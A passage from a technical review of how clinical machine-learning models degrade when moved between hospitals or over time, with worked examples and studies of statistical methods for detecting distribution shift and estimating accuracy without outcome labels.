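To catch 60% of sepsis cases with Epic's sepsis score, the four health systems needed alert thresholds from 14 to 37, so a threshold copied from Emory would miss far more cases at Michigan. Epic's end-of-life index, which predicts death within a year, also gave different results in different groups at a single threshold of 45. It caught 63% of deaths among patients with metastatic cancer and wrongly flagged 30% of survivors. Among people aged 65 or older in the general population, it caught 23% of deaths and wrongly flagged 2% of survivors.

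Calibration also drifts with time, as treatments improve or doctors start to diagnose a disease more often. Li, Salimi-Khorshidi and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of risk prediction models applied to longitudinal electronic health record data*, studied this with the records of 1.1 million patients in England. They compared how well established regressions, random forests and a neural network that reads a patient's history as a sequence predicted heart failure, stroke and coronary heart disease. In one test, they trained the models on records from before 2000 and applied them to patients from 2000 to 2010. All the models did worse under the shifts, but the neural network still performed best. Updating a model with recent data could improve its ranking of patients and still leave it miscalibrated if the disease had become rarer or more common.

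Only 53% of the external tests in the Tufts analysis reported any measure of calibration, and many of those used a statistical test that does not show whether the predicted risks are too high or too low.

### Schizophrenia, surgery and delirium

A model can also fail outside its original dataset because it learned little from that dataset. In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024) used data from five international trials of antipsychotic drugs to predict which patients with schizophrenia would be in remission after four weeks. The data covered 1,513 patients and 217 predictors, including symptoms, psychiatric history and blood tests. Their main model was an elastic net, a regression that shrinks its weights and sets many of them to zero. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, for which chance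 is 0.50.

| Training and test data | Average balanced accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Same patients for both | 0.72 | 0.66–0.77 |
| Cross-validation within one trial | 0.60 | 0.56–0.67 |
| Trained on one trial, tested on another | 0.54 | 0.48–0.61 |
| Trained on four trials, tested on the fifth | 0.54 | 0.50–0.58 |

Cross-validation halved the model's apparent lead over chance, and testing on another trial removed more than half of what was left. Only three of the 20 pairs of trials gave results above chance. Chekroud and colleagues suggest that "schizophrenia" covers patients at very different stages, that the trials may have lacked the most useful data, and that outcomes may depend on details of a trial that are the same for all its patients, so a model fitted to one trial can't learn their effect. Pooling four trials should have helped with the last problem but didn't. Even within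 a single trial, the model beat chance in only three of the five, so there was little accuracy above chance for the shift to remove. These were also controlled trials with similar protocols, and ordinary clinics differ more.

Models that predict hypothermia during surgery, a body temperature below 36 °C, scored lower in external validation. *AI Models Fail External Hypothermia Validation* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* of 28 studies with 60,796 patients. The pooled C-index, which equals AUROC for a yes-or-no outcome, was 0.84 on training data, 0.84 in internal validation and 0.76 in external validation. Yesil attributes the drop to overfitting, but overfitting to the training patients should have lowered the internal validation score too. Differences between hospitals are a better explanation, unless the few studies that reported external tests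 had weaker models. The pooled figures mix different kinds of algorithm, so we can't tell from them whether tree ensembles lost more than regressions.

A model for delirium, a state of acute confusion, lost much less performance at a second hospital. Yesil's *AI Delirium Model Survives External Hospital Testing* (2026), which summarizes a study in *JAMA Network Open*, reports that Mount Sinai Hospital in New York built the model from several types of data, including the text of clinical notes. The model then ran without retraining at Mount Sinai Morningside, where patients were about three years older and differed in diagnoses and rates of dementia. Its AUROC was 0.94 at the first hospital and 0.91 at the second. The two hospitals belong to one health system, so they may share documentation habits that a more distant hospital would not. Live use can also inflate measured performance if staff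 look harder for delirium in the patients the model flags and so record more of it among them.

### Tree ensembles and regressions outside their home hospital

These studies don't settle whether tree ensembles lose more performance than regressions. The cleanest test is the schizophrenia study, where the researchers repeated every analysis with random forests. When they trained on four trials and tested on the fifth, the forest's balanced accuracy was 0.53 and the elastic net's was 0.54. The forest overfitted far more, so its performance dropped much further from its score on the training patients, but a developer who had used cross-validation would not have relied on the training score.

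Tree ensembles have often performed best in hospitals. Another direct comparison covered 362,926 patient encounters at seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. A boosted-tree warning score called eCARTv5 had an AUROC of 0.895, compared with 0.831 for the National Early Warning Score, a points table that a nurse can add up by hand, and 0.808 for Epic's Deterioration Index. Developers of eCARTv5 took part in the comparison, so the result calls for some caution. The Deterioration Index's AUROC varied from 0.72 to 0.85 across the seven hospitals.

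However, a model that scores higher in a new hospital has not necessarily lost less accuracy in the move. eCARTv5 may have had a larger lead in the hospitals where it was developed, and Epic changed several things at once between its two sepsis models. The evidence modestly favors the ensembles as the more accurate models in new hospitals, but it doesn't show that they are less sensitive to the move.

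### Accuracy and benefit

The Deterioration Index had a lower AUROC at Yale than a points table, but its introduction elsewhere coincided with a fall in deaths. RWJBarnabas Health (2026), a hospital group in New Jersey, studied 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. The score updated every 15 minutes and automatically called a rapid response team when a patient reached the highest risk category. In-hospital deaths among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% before the programme to 18.6% after it.

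The fall in deaths does not show how well the index separates patients who will deteriorate from those who won't. Deaths also depend on whether a score tells staff something they didn't know and gets a specialist to the bedside sooner, so a mediocre score can save lives and an excellent one can be useless. It is still unclear whether the delirium model benefits patients. Monthly detection rose from 9.2% to 19.6% of admissions after it went live, but the study did not show shorter stays or fewer complications.

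The New Jersey study also can't show that the index itself caused the fall in mortality. It compares patients before and after a change, so anything else that improved over the same period could have contributed. The crude figures imply a 24% reduction in the odds of death. Adjusting for the patients' risk shrank this to 18%, which suggests that the later patients were somewhat less ill, but adjustment can cover only recorded differences. If the programme led nurses to take measurements more often, more patients with mild illness might have reached the high-risk category, which would lower the death rate in that group without saving anyone.

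The size of the effect is another reason for caution. Rapid response calls rose from 25.3% of high-risk stays to 37.5%, about 12 more per 100. An 18% reduction in the odds of death, from a baseline death rate of 23.1%, means about three fewer deaths per 100. If the extra calls accounted for the whole reduction, fewer than four of them would have prevented each death, which seems implausible. The hospital group credits the whole programme, including staff training and greater awareness, and the study's senior author said the benefit came from "the partnership around the algorithm".

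Other designs can provide stronger evidence of cause and effect. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024), a cohort study of alerts based on the same index, used a regression discontinuity. Alerts start at a fixed score, and patients just above and just below it are nearly identical, except that only those above it trigger an alert. A sudden difference in outcomes at that score is therefore probably due to the alert. According to The Hospitalist, the study included 9,938 patients at Stanford. It found that escalations of care, such as transfers to intensive care, dropped by about 10 percentage points at the threshold, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 20 points. The estimate applies only to patients near the threshold, and fewer escalations do not necessarily mean fewer deaths.

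Randomisation removes the need to assume that two groups are alike. In a trial with 60,893 hospital encounters, researchers randomly assigned groups of patients to usual care or to a different warning system, which uses how closely nurses are watching each patient. Patients monitored with the system had a 35.6% lower risk of death and 11.2% shorter hospital stays.

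## Detecting that the population has changed

A hospital may wait weeks or months for the outcomes that would reveal a drop in a classifier's accuracy, but it has new patients' features immediately. It can compare them with the features in the source records and treat a difference as a warning. This comparison is a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of data differ by more than chance would explain if both came from the same population.

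### Three ways to compare two sets of records

The simplest method compares one column at a time. For a numerical column such as age, the usual choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For each age, it computes the share of source patients and the share of new patients who are that age or younger, and its statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. For a categorical column, a chi-squared test compares the counts. Either test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the population has not changed. The hospital raises an alarm if the p-value is below a chosen level, often 5%.

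A table with 20 columns needs 20 tests, one per column. If nothing has changed and the columns are independent, at least one of the 20 p-values will fall below 5% in 64% of comparisons. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so an alarm requires a p-value below 0.25%, which keeps the overall rate of false alarms at or below 5%. The correction also makes real changes harder to detect. With 100 records from each population, the gap in a single column has to exceed about 0.19 to raise an alarm without the correction and 0.26 with it.

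Column-by-column tests also miss changes in how columns are related. Suppose that in both hospitals half the patients are over 60 and half take a certain drug. Both columns pass the test, even if one hospital gives the drug mostly to older patients and the other mostly to younger ones.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole records and so can pick up such a change. It needs a similarity function, which gives 1 for two identical records and less as they get further apart. The statistic is

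$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k}_{\text{source, source}} + \overline{k}_{\text{new, new}} - 2\,\overline{k}_{\text{source, new}},$$

where each $\overline{k}$ is the average similarity over pairs of records from the populations named. If the populations are the same, the three averages are equal and the statistic is zero, apart from sampling error. To judge whether it is large enough for an alarm, the hospital pools all the records, shuffles the labels that mark them as source or new, and recomputes the statistic, perhaps a thousand times. It raises an alarm if the real value exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of records, which makes the method slow on large samples.

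The remaining method is the domain classifier that DISDE uses to build its shared population, here employed as a detector. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) sets out the procedure:

1. Take equal numbers of source and new records, and label each record by its origin.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training part and a test part.
3. Train a classifier on the training part to predict a record's origin. For tables, boosted trees are a natural choice.
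4. Measure its accuracy on the test part.
5. Raise an alarm if the accuracy is higher than coin-tossing would plausibly achieve.

If the populations are the same, the accuracy over $n$ test records has a mean of 50% and a variance of about $1/(4n)$, a formula that *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) also gives. With 100 test records the standard deviation is 5 points, so an accuracy above about 58% is reason to raise an alarm.

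The table shows the results of using these methods to compare each of the three hospitals in the running example with the source hospital, where 20% of patients have a high marker. For the MMD, two patients have a similarity of 1 if their markers are at the same level and 0 otherwise.

| | Referral centre | Outbreak hospital | Heart hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of shift | covariate | label | concept |
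| Patients with a high marker | 60% | 50% | 20% |
| MMD² | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Accuracy of the best domain classifier | 70% | 65% | 50% |
| Marker rule's shift gap, points | −2.0 | −5.9 | −8.0 |

The best domain classifier for the referral centre assigns high-marker patients to the centre and the others to the source hospital. It correctly classifies 60% of the centre's patients and 80% of the source hospital's, or 70% overall. For the heart hospital, no domain classifier can do better than chance, however many readings it has, because the marker has the same distribution there as at the source hospital. Domain classifiers therefore detect the shift most easily at the referral centre, where the marker rule loses the least accuracy, and cannot detect it at the heart hospital, where the rule loses the most.

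A real table has more columns, and some of them would probably differ at the heart hospital. If its patients were older, a domain classifier would raise an alarm because of their ages. The alarm would be right, but more or less by accident, since its strength would depend on the difference in ages and not on how much the meaning of a high marker had changed.

### How many records a test needs

With 40 test records, a domain classifier that is right 70% of the time raises an alarm in about 80% of samples, and with 100 test records it almost always does. Smaller shifts take far more data to detect. If the share of high-marker patients rose from 20% to 22%, the best domain classifier would be right 51% of the time, and an 80% chance of an alarm would take about 15,000 test records. Training the classifier also takes records, and *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* lists having to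 split the data between training and testing as a disadvantage on small datasets.

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared the methods on altered test images from two standard collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10. They added noise, rotated and shifted images, or removed part of one class, at various strengths. They also tried a fourth method, which separately tests the predicted probabilities for each class from the classifier already in use. The table gives the share of simulated shifts that each method detected at the 5% level.

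| Method | 10 new records | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column-by-column tests on the raw data | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Column-by-column tests on the classifier's outputs | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on the raw data | 14% | 28% | 55% | not run |
| Domain classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Testing the classifier's outputs worked best overall. One likely reason is that it replaces hundreds or thousands of pixel values with ten probabilities, so the Bonferroni correction is much milder. The method misses any shift that leaves the distribution of outputs unchanged, which Rabanser and colleagues expect to be rare unless someone designs one. The advantage may be smaller for raw tabular data, which usually has far fewer columns than images have pixels.

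The averages combine very different detection rates. With 100 new records, tests on the outputs detected 82% of the large shifts and 14% of the small ones. A shift that affects only a tenth of the records is also hard to detect. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* describes a common medical case, in which developers validate a model on a varied population and a hospital then uses it mainly on one subgroup. This shift is hard to detect because every new patient resembles some patient in the validation data, and the features that define the subgroup are often not recorded.

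### False alarms and harmless shifts

A 5% false alarm rate applies to a single comparison. A hospital that tests a new batch of records every week at that rate should expect two or three false alarms a year and has a 93% chance of at least one. The standard tests also assume that records are independent. If a table has five visits by the same patient, a test treats them as five independent records and will raise false alarms too often.

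Large samples cause a different problem, because these tests check whether two populations differ at all, and two real populations nearly always do. With 100,000 test records, a domain classifier needs only 50.3% accuracy to trigger an alarm. The rise in high-marker patients from 20% to 22% would trigger one, although under covariate shift it would lower the marker rule's accuracy by only 0.1 points. A very small p-value can therefore result from a large shift or just from a large sample.

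Rabanser and colleagues' tests detected a shift between MNIST's training and test digits, which came from one random split and should have matched. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right, while those in the test set were more open and centred. A test on the sixes alone gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The difference had no noticeable effect on accuracy. In another experiment, they trained a classifier on photographs of objects taken from one side and applied it to photographs taken from the other. The tests detected the change, but the classifier's accuracy did not suffer.

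One way to tell harmful shifts from benign ones is to collect a few outcomes. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the new records that the domain classifier most confidently assigns to the new population, then checking the original classifier's accuracy on them. In their experiments, this gave a good approximation of target accuracy with labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the records. At the referral centre, the check would select high-marker patients, for whom the marker rule is right 90% of the time, so it would correctly suggest little harm. At the heart hospital, nobody would run the check, because no alarm would have prompted it.

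Some methods test for harm directly. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines a harmful shift as one that raises the classifier's expected loss too far above its level on the source population, and tests for such shifts while limiting false alarms. But expected loss depends on outcomes, so a detector without labels has to use a substitute.

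### Detectors based on disagreement

Several recent detectors use disagreement between models. If a second model performs as well as the original classifier on source records but makes the opposite prediction for many new ones, the source data evidently did not determine what to predict for those new records. There is then little reason to trust the original classifier on them. If no such second model exists, the source data do determine the predictions.

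Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, turned this idea into a detector called Detectron. For a classifier with two classes, it works as follows:

1. Take a small batch of new records and give each one the opposite of the label that the classifier predicts for it.
2. Add the batch to the training data with so little weight that contradicting every prediction in it is worth less than classifying one more source record correctly.
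3. Train a second model of the same kind on the combined data. Stop early if its performance on other source records drops by more than 5%.
4. Remove the new records on which the second model contradicts the classifier, and train another model on what remains, up to five models in all. The disagreement rate is the share of the batch that at least one of them contradicts.
5. Repeat the whole procedure with 100 batches of the same size from held-out source data. Raise an alarm if the new batch's disagreement rate is higher than 95% of these.

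The procedure works for boosted trees and random forests as well as neural networks. A variant called Detectron (Entropy) averages the predictions of all the models and compares how uncertain those averages are on new and source records.

In the running example, Detectron would never raise an alarm if the table contained only the marker. A training set of 5,000 source records has about 1,000 high-marker patients, 900 of them sick. A second model that called high-marker patients healthy would get 800 more source records wrong, and no gain on the new batch could offset that. Raising no alarm is reasonable at the referral centre, where the rule loses two points, but it is a failure at the heart hospital. It is also a failure at the outbreak hospital, where an ordinary domain classifier would have raised an alarm. Ginsberg and colleagues designed the method for covariate shift and warn that it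 may miss harmful shifts when the original classifier is too simple.

The 90-year-old patients from the section on ensembles would have the opposite effect. No source patient was over 70, so a second ensemble could add an age cut above 70 and disagree with the first on every 90-year-old without losing accuracy on the source data. Detectron would raise an alarm, although the first ensemble's error on these patients does not change its accuracy at a decision threshold of 50%. Disagreement shows that the training data do not determine a prediction, but the prediction may still be correct.

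Detectron needs the original training data at every hospital that uses it, which privacy rules may forbid, and it has to train new models for each batch. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposed D3M to avoid both problems. The classifier is a neural network whose last layer has a probability distribution over its weights instead of fixed values. For each batch, D3M draws many versions of the predictions from this distribution, compares each version with the network's average prediction, and records the highest rate of disagreement. It raises an alarm if this rate is unusually high compared with the rates for batches of held-out source data. D3M requires a classifier trained by gradient descent, so it cannot monitor a tree ensemble.

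Both papers used a small public heart disease dataset. The source and target patients come from different hospitals, and the classifier does much worse on the target patients. The table gives the share of target batches that triggered an alarm.

| Detector | Models used | 10 patients | 20 patients | 50 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectron (Entropy) | boosted trees | 45% | 88% | 100% |
| Detectron | boosted trees | 24% | 57% | 82% |
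| Domain classifier | boosted trees | 15% | 51% | 98% |
| D3M | neural network | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| Tests on the classifier's outputs | neural network | 13% | 22% | 46% |
| MMD with a learned similarity | neural network | 9% | 12% | 27% |

The domain classifier nearly matches the best version of Detectron once there are 50 patients, so Detectron's advantage is mainly in very small batches. D3M's results varied a lot between its ten runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points at 50 patients. The comparison also favors D3M, because Nguyen and colleagues ran it at a 10% false alarm level but gave figures for its competitors identical to those Ginsberg and colleagues had obtained at 5%. They also left out Detectron (Entropy), the strongest competitor on this dataset.

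### CALD, a detector for tabular foundation models

Detectron's repeated retraining does not suit tabular foundation models, which are not trained on each new table. *When to Trust a PFN* introduces CALD, a detector built for these models, and tests it with two of them, TabPFN and TabICL, on 14 shifted datasets. CALD adjusts only the model's decoder, the last layers that turn internal representations into predictions.

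1. Set aside some labelled source records as an anchor set. Take a batch of 128 new records without labels, and note the model's predictions for them.
2. Train the decoder for 50 short steps towards two goals at once, which are to predict the anchor outcomes correctly and to contradict the noted predictions on the batch.
3. Record the model's remaining loss on the anchor set, then restore the original decoder.
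4. Do the same with 50 batches of held-out source records. Raise an alarm if the new batch's anchor loss is lower than about 95% of theirs.

A low anchor loss suggests that the population has changed. When the batch resembles the anchor set, training a model to contradict the predictions on the batch also worsens its predictions on the anchor set, so the anchor loss stays high. When the batch is unfamiliar, the model can learn to contradict those predictions with little effect on its anchor predictions, so the anchor loss can fall.

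The study counts a shift as harmful if it lowers accuracy by more than 4.8 points. Seven of the 14 datasets had harmful shifts. On six of those, CALD raised an alarm for at least 99% of batches with the better of the two foundation models. Results were weaker on the seven ordinary tabular datasets than on the other seven, which are images or text converted to numbers. The table below gives the share of batches that triggered an alarm on each ordinary tabular dataset, next to the result of an MMD test.

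| Dataset | Shift gap, points | CALD with TabPFN | CALD with TabICL | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | +9.4 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Diabetes readmission | +2.3 | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Credit default | −2.8 | 100% | 24% | 100% |
| Census income | −3.1 | 2% | 58% | 100% |
| Bank marketing | −4.4 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Heart disease | −15.6 | 71% | 71% | 100% |
| Forest cover | −83.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

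The MMD test raises an alarm for every shift, harmful or not, so its alarms can't be used to tell which shifts are harmful. CALD does better, but on diabetes readmission it raised an alarm for nearly every batch even though accuracy had gone up. The 4.8-point line between harmful and benign shifts also deserves some scepticism, because it comes from a calculation of sampling error, and a bank that lost 4.4 points of accuracy might well want the alarm.

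The study proves two results about CALD, but only the limit on false alarms is useful in practice. With 50 source batches and a 5% level, at most 7% of unshifted batches trigger an alarm on average, and the measured rates were between 6.4% and 6.8%. The limit holds only if the settings are fixed in advance, but for the results in the table, the researchers chose a learning rate for each dataset with the help of shifted data. A single fixed learning rate gave similar detection rates on average but caught only 29% of the heart disease batches with TabPFN.

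The other result is a theorem that the anchor loss will be lower, on average, under extreme shifts, where the source and target have almost nothing in common. The researchers estimated the theorem's condition on ten datasets, and it failed on all of them. They then measured the interference between the two training goals directly and found the predicted pattern on nine of the ten, so their explanation of why CALD works seems sound even though the theorem guarantees nothing for these datasets. They also show that no detector of this kind can raise alarms for all harmful shifts and only those. The change in accuracy depends on how many cases move into the region where the model makes mistakes, and that region can't be located without outcomes. One remedy, which depends on the model's calibration, is to require a fall in the model's average confidence before any alarm. This raised the share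 of benign batches with no alarm from 50% to 83% and lowered detection of harmful shifts only from 80% to 77%.

To isolate concept shift, the researchers applied a fixed permutation to the class labels of the test records and left the features unchanged. Accuracy fell by 52 to 98 points across ten datasets. They scored detection by AUROC, here the chance that CALD rates a shifted batch as more suspicious than an unshifted one. On nine datasets, AUROC stayed within 0.03 of its value without shift. On forest cover, it rose from 0.57 to 0.79 because the sampling had slightly disturbed the features. Label shift was much easier to detect, with AUROCs of 0.92 or more on seven datasets. It went undetected where the features of the two classes overlap so much that a new prevalence hardly changes the overall distribution of features.

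The concept shift result was certain in advance, because CALD's inputs were the same with and without the shift. The size of the loss still matters, because it shows that a model can go from mostly right to almost always wrong without any label-free detector flagging the change. On tables like those in WhyShift, where concept shift is the main cause of large performance drops, a detector without outcomes would have to rely on the features changing at the same time.

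### Shift detection in Toronto's hospitals

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, studied shift detection using the records of 143,049 patients admitted to general medicine wards at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and August 2020. Their model, a neural network that processes a patient's record as a sequence, used 91 features, such as laboratory tests and transfusions, to predict every 24 hours whether the patient would die in hospital within two weeks. The detector applied an MMD test to the model's outputs. The researchers chose this combination because it did best on artificial shifts, then ran it on real ones.

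The detector found no shift between men and women. It did find one for patients under 65, which was larger the younger they were, and for patients who arrived from nursing homes or other acute care hospitals. It also flagged a shift when a model trained at community hospitals moved to academic ones, but not in the other direction. It found no shift when two hospitals switched in 2015 to a more sensitive version of the troponin test, which detects heart damage, but it flagged one at another hospital after doctors changed how often they ordered two other blood tests. It found no shift for the COVID-19 pandemic as a whole, because pooling several months diluted a shift in April 2020, during the first wave. That shift appeared when the researchers used a 14-day moving window.

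The researchers used the recorded deaths to check separately for harm, which the detector did not measure. After the move from community to academic hospitals, the AUROC fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or over and rose by 0.07 for younger ones. After the changes in blood tests, it fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. A doctor could not have learned from an alarm about the whole population which patients had become harder to predict.

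Subasri and colleagues also retrained the model whenever the detector raised an alarm. They report that during the pandemic this improved its AUROC by 0.44 over a model left unchanged. An AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have had at most 0.56, barely better than chance. The 0.44 is hard to believe as reported, because the same kind of model had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.87 for the main groups of diagnoses.

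Nguyen and colleagues also tested D3M on hospital records, with models that again predicted death within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 lost little or no accuracy in the following half-years, and D3M rarely raised an alarm. A model trained only on patients aged 18 to 52 did clearly worse as the researchers mixed in more older patients, and D3M detected this, as did every other method they tried. The test on the later half-years is more informative because it checks whether a detector ignores harmless change in real records, whereas an age shift that large is easy to detect.

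### Mapping change across months and sites

An alarm does not show what has changed, but *dashi*, a Python library by Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026), helps an analyst find out. It divides a table into batches by month or by site and measures the Jensen–Shannon distance between every pair of batches. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no values in common. For the marker readings, the source hospital is at a distance of 0.35 from the referral centre and 0 from the heart hospital. The library then draws each batch as a point on a map, where similar batches lie close together and a sudden change appears as a jump.

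If outcomes are available, the library can draw the map separately for each outcome class, which makes concept shift visible. In the running example, 2.6% of healthy patients in the source hospital have a high marker, compared with 11.6% in the heart hospital. The library also trains random forests or boosted trees on each batch and tests them on all the others.

Fernández-Narro and colleagues illustrate it with three case studies. One simulates 96,000 gestational diabetes test records from 2021 to 2024. For the first two years, the simulated hospital recorded many diagnoses late or wrongly. The maps for each outcome showed that, until around the start of 2023, many women recorded as diabetic had low blood glucose. Random forests trained on the early years did badly on the later ones. Because the researchers planted the fault, the example shows what concept shift looks like on the maps, but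 not how often an analyst would notice it unprompted.

Another case study compares types of health care institution in Mexico's COVID-19 registry, using 4,000 records a year from 2020 to 2024. Two types were far from the rest on the map. The researchers excluded both from the tests of predictive performance, along with other institutions that had too few records or almost no negative cases. The study therefore cannot show whether distance on the map went with worse predictions.

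The largest case study covers 2,574,230 emergency calls in the Valencia region of Spain between 2014 and 2025. The task was to predict from the dispatcher's notes whether a patient's life was in immediate danger. The maps showed an abrupt break at the end of 2014, when the emergency service changed its protocols and storage system, and models trained on data from before the break did worst in later years. The maps also showed a change in March 2020, which the researchers could not explain. Every model did better than usual in 2020, whichever year it had been trained on, so an alarm that year would have correctly signalled a change in the population but wrongly suggested that the models had got worse. Fernández-Narro and colleagues attribute the improvement to lockdown, which cut the number and variety of accidents and left an easier mix of calls.

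### Distance as a gauge of severity

If larger distances went with larger losses, a hospital could at least use the distance to judge how worried to be. The running example is a counterexample, but the pattern might still hold in real shifts. *TABMF* (Kamel, Atienza and colleagues, 2026) offers the most encouraging evidence. Its system, TabMF, adapts a tabular foundation model to summarise a whole labelled table as a single list of numbers. The researchers used it to measure the distance between source and target records in nine TableShift tasks, and compared the distances with the average loss of accuracy across many methods. The rank correlation, which is 1 if the tasks fall in the same order by distance and by loss, was 0.933 for the version built on TabICL and 0.917 for the one built on TabPFN. For a set of conventional summary statistics, it was 0.733.

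With only nine tasks, swapping two neighbouring tasks in the ranking is enough to lower the rank correlation from 0.933 to 0.917, and a rough 95% interval around 0.933 runs from 0.7 to 0.99. Kamel and colleagues themselves decline to rank the methods on this evidence. Gardner and colleagues included a task in TableShift only if models lost a significant amount of accuracy on it, so the result cannot show whether a short distance means that a shift is harmless.

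TabMF's distance also depends on the outcomes, because the labels are part of the table it summarises. This makes it unsuitable as an early warning for a hospital still waiting for outcomes. Kamel and colleagues used up to 8,192 labelled records from each population, and with that many from the target, a hospital could measure its classifier's accuracy directly to within about a percentage point. In TableShift, the loss of accuracy tends to be larger where the prevalence has changed more, and the distance may partly reflect the change in prevalence.

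## Estimating accuracy on the new population

A hospital that has detected a shift still needs to know how accurate its classifier is now. Until it learns the new patients' outcomes, it can only estimate accuracy from the labelled source records, the new patients' features and an assumption about what changed. The features alone can't confirm that assumption.

### Reweighting the source records

Importance weighting is the standard method under covariate shift. It gives each held-out source record a weight equal to how much more common its features are in the target than in the source, $w(x) = q(x)/p(x)$, and then computes the weighted accuracy. At the referral centre, 60% of patients have a high marker against 20% in the source hospital, so high-marker records get a weight of 3. Low-marker records get 40/80, or 0.5. The estimate is

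$$0.20 \times 3 \times 0.90 + 0.80 \times 0.5 \times 0.95 = 0.54 + 0.38 = 0.92,$$

which is the rule's true accuracy there.

With many columns, developers can't count how common each combination of values is, so they usually get the weights from a domain classifier, which estimates the chance $c$ that a record comes from the target. If the two samples are equally large, the weight is $c/(1-c)$. A high-marker record has a 75% chance of coming from the referral centre, so its weight is again 3.

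Weighting makes the accuracy estimate less precise, because a few records with large weights dominate the result. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of records is $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, which gives 2,500 for 5,000 source records weighted to match the referral centre. Precision falls quickly as the populations become less alike, and weighting cannot estimate accuracy on 90-year-olds if the source has no patients over 70.

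At the heart hospital, every weight is 1 because the marker has the same distribution as in the source. Importance weighting therefore gives an estimate of 94%, but the true accuracy is 86%.

A fault in the data can make the method's estimates wrong in the same way. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) used a boosted-tree model that predicts which customers of a music service will cancel. In one scenario, they changed the mix of customers so that more had low activity. In another, they imitated a failed join between two data tables, which recorded zero activity for a random half of the customers, whatever their real activity. The table gives the average error of each estimate of the model's F1 score, which combines the share of cases found with the share of alarms that are right. Optimal transport, the rival method, matches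 each new record to a labelled source record and uses that record's outcome, on the assumption that only the recorded values changed.

| What changed | Assuming no change in F1 | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method works well only for the kind of change it assumes. When both changes happened together, assuming that nothing had changed gave a smaller error than either method. Leest and colleagues propose using the pipeline's logs to find out which columns broke, then reproducing the fault in the labelled source records and reweighting them. In their experiments on real tables with simulated faults, treating the two causes separately generally improved the estimates. The approach needs logs that reveal the fault.

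### Recovering the new prevalence

Under label shift, the rule's sensitivity (81.8%) and its false alarm rate among healthy patients (2.6%) stay the same, and only the prevalence $\pi$ changes. The developer can read both rates off the confusion matrix, the table of predicted against actual outcomes on held-out source records. The share of new patients whom the rule calls sick must then be

$$0.818\,\pi + 0.026\,(1 - \pi).$$

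At the outbreak hospital, the rule calls 50.1% of patients sick. Solving for the prevalence gives

$$\pi = \frac{0.501 - 0.026}{0.818 - 0.026} = 0.60,$$

which is correct, and so is the accuracy of 88.1% that follows from it. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. With more than two classes, the developer solves one such equation for each class.

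The method works with any classifier, but a weak one makes the estimate noisy. If a classifier called 60% of sick patients and 50% of healthy patients sick, the denominator would be 0.10, and a one-point error in the share of positive predictions would become a ten-point error in the estimated prevalence.

Applied to all three hospitals, the two methods give these estimates:

| | Referral centre | Outbreak hospital | Heart hospital |
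|---|---|---|---|
| Type of shift | covariate | label | concept |
| True accuracy | 92% | 88.1% | 86% |
| Importance weighting | 92% | 92.5% | 94% |
| Confusion matrix | 86.1% | 88.1% | 94% |

Sometimes the estimated prevalence is impossible, which shows that the label shift assumption is wrong. Under label shift, the marker rule can call no more than 81.8% of patients sick, even if every patient has the disease. A hospital where it called 90% sick would get an estimated prevalence of 110%, which would rule out pure label shift. None of the three hospitals here has an impossible estimate.

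### Confidence and agreement

Another family of methods estimates accuracy from the classifier's confidence, the probability it gives to the class it predicts. The marker rule is 90% confident when it predicts disease and 95% confident when it predicts health. Its average confidence is 92% at the referral centre and 94% at the heart hospital. For this rule, average confidence always equals the importance-weighted estimate, so it fails wherever that estimate fails.

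Neural networks are often overconfident, so developers first correct the networks' confidence on held-out source data. Temperature scaling, a common correction, divides the network's raw scores by a number chosen so that average confidence matches accuracy. A related method, difference of confidences, measures how far average confidence falls from source to target and subtracts that drop from the held-out accuracy.

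Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, argue that a single correction for all classes goes wrong when one class is rare, because networks tend to be overconfident about the common class and underconfident about the rare one. Suppose a network averages 97% confidence in its "healthy" predictions and gets 92% of them right, and averages 70% confidence in its "sick" predictions and gets 85% of them right. On the original population, 80% of its predictions are "healthy", so its average confidence is 91.6% and its accuracy is 90.6%. At a new hospital where half its predictions are "healthy", its average confidence drops by 8.1 points to 83.5%. Difference of confidences subtracts that drop from the original accuracy and estimates 82.5%. If each kind of prediction is as reliable as before, the true accuracy is 88.5%, which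 is also the estimate from correcting each class separately.

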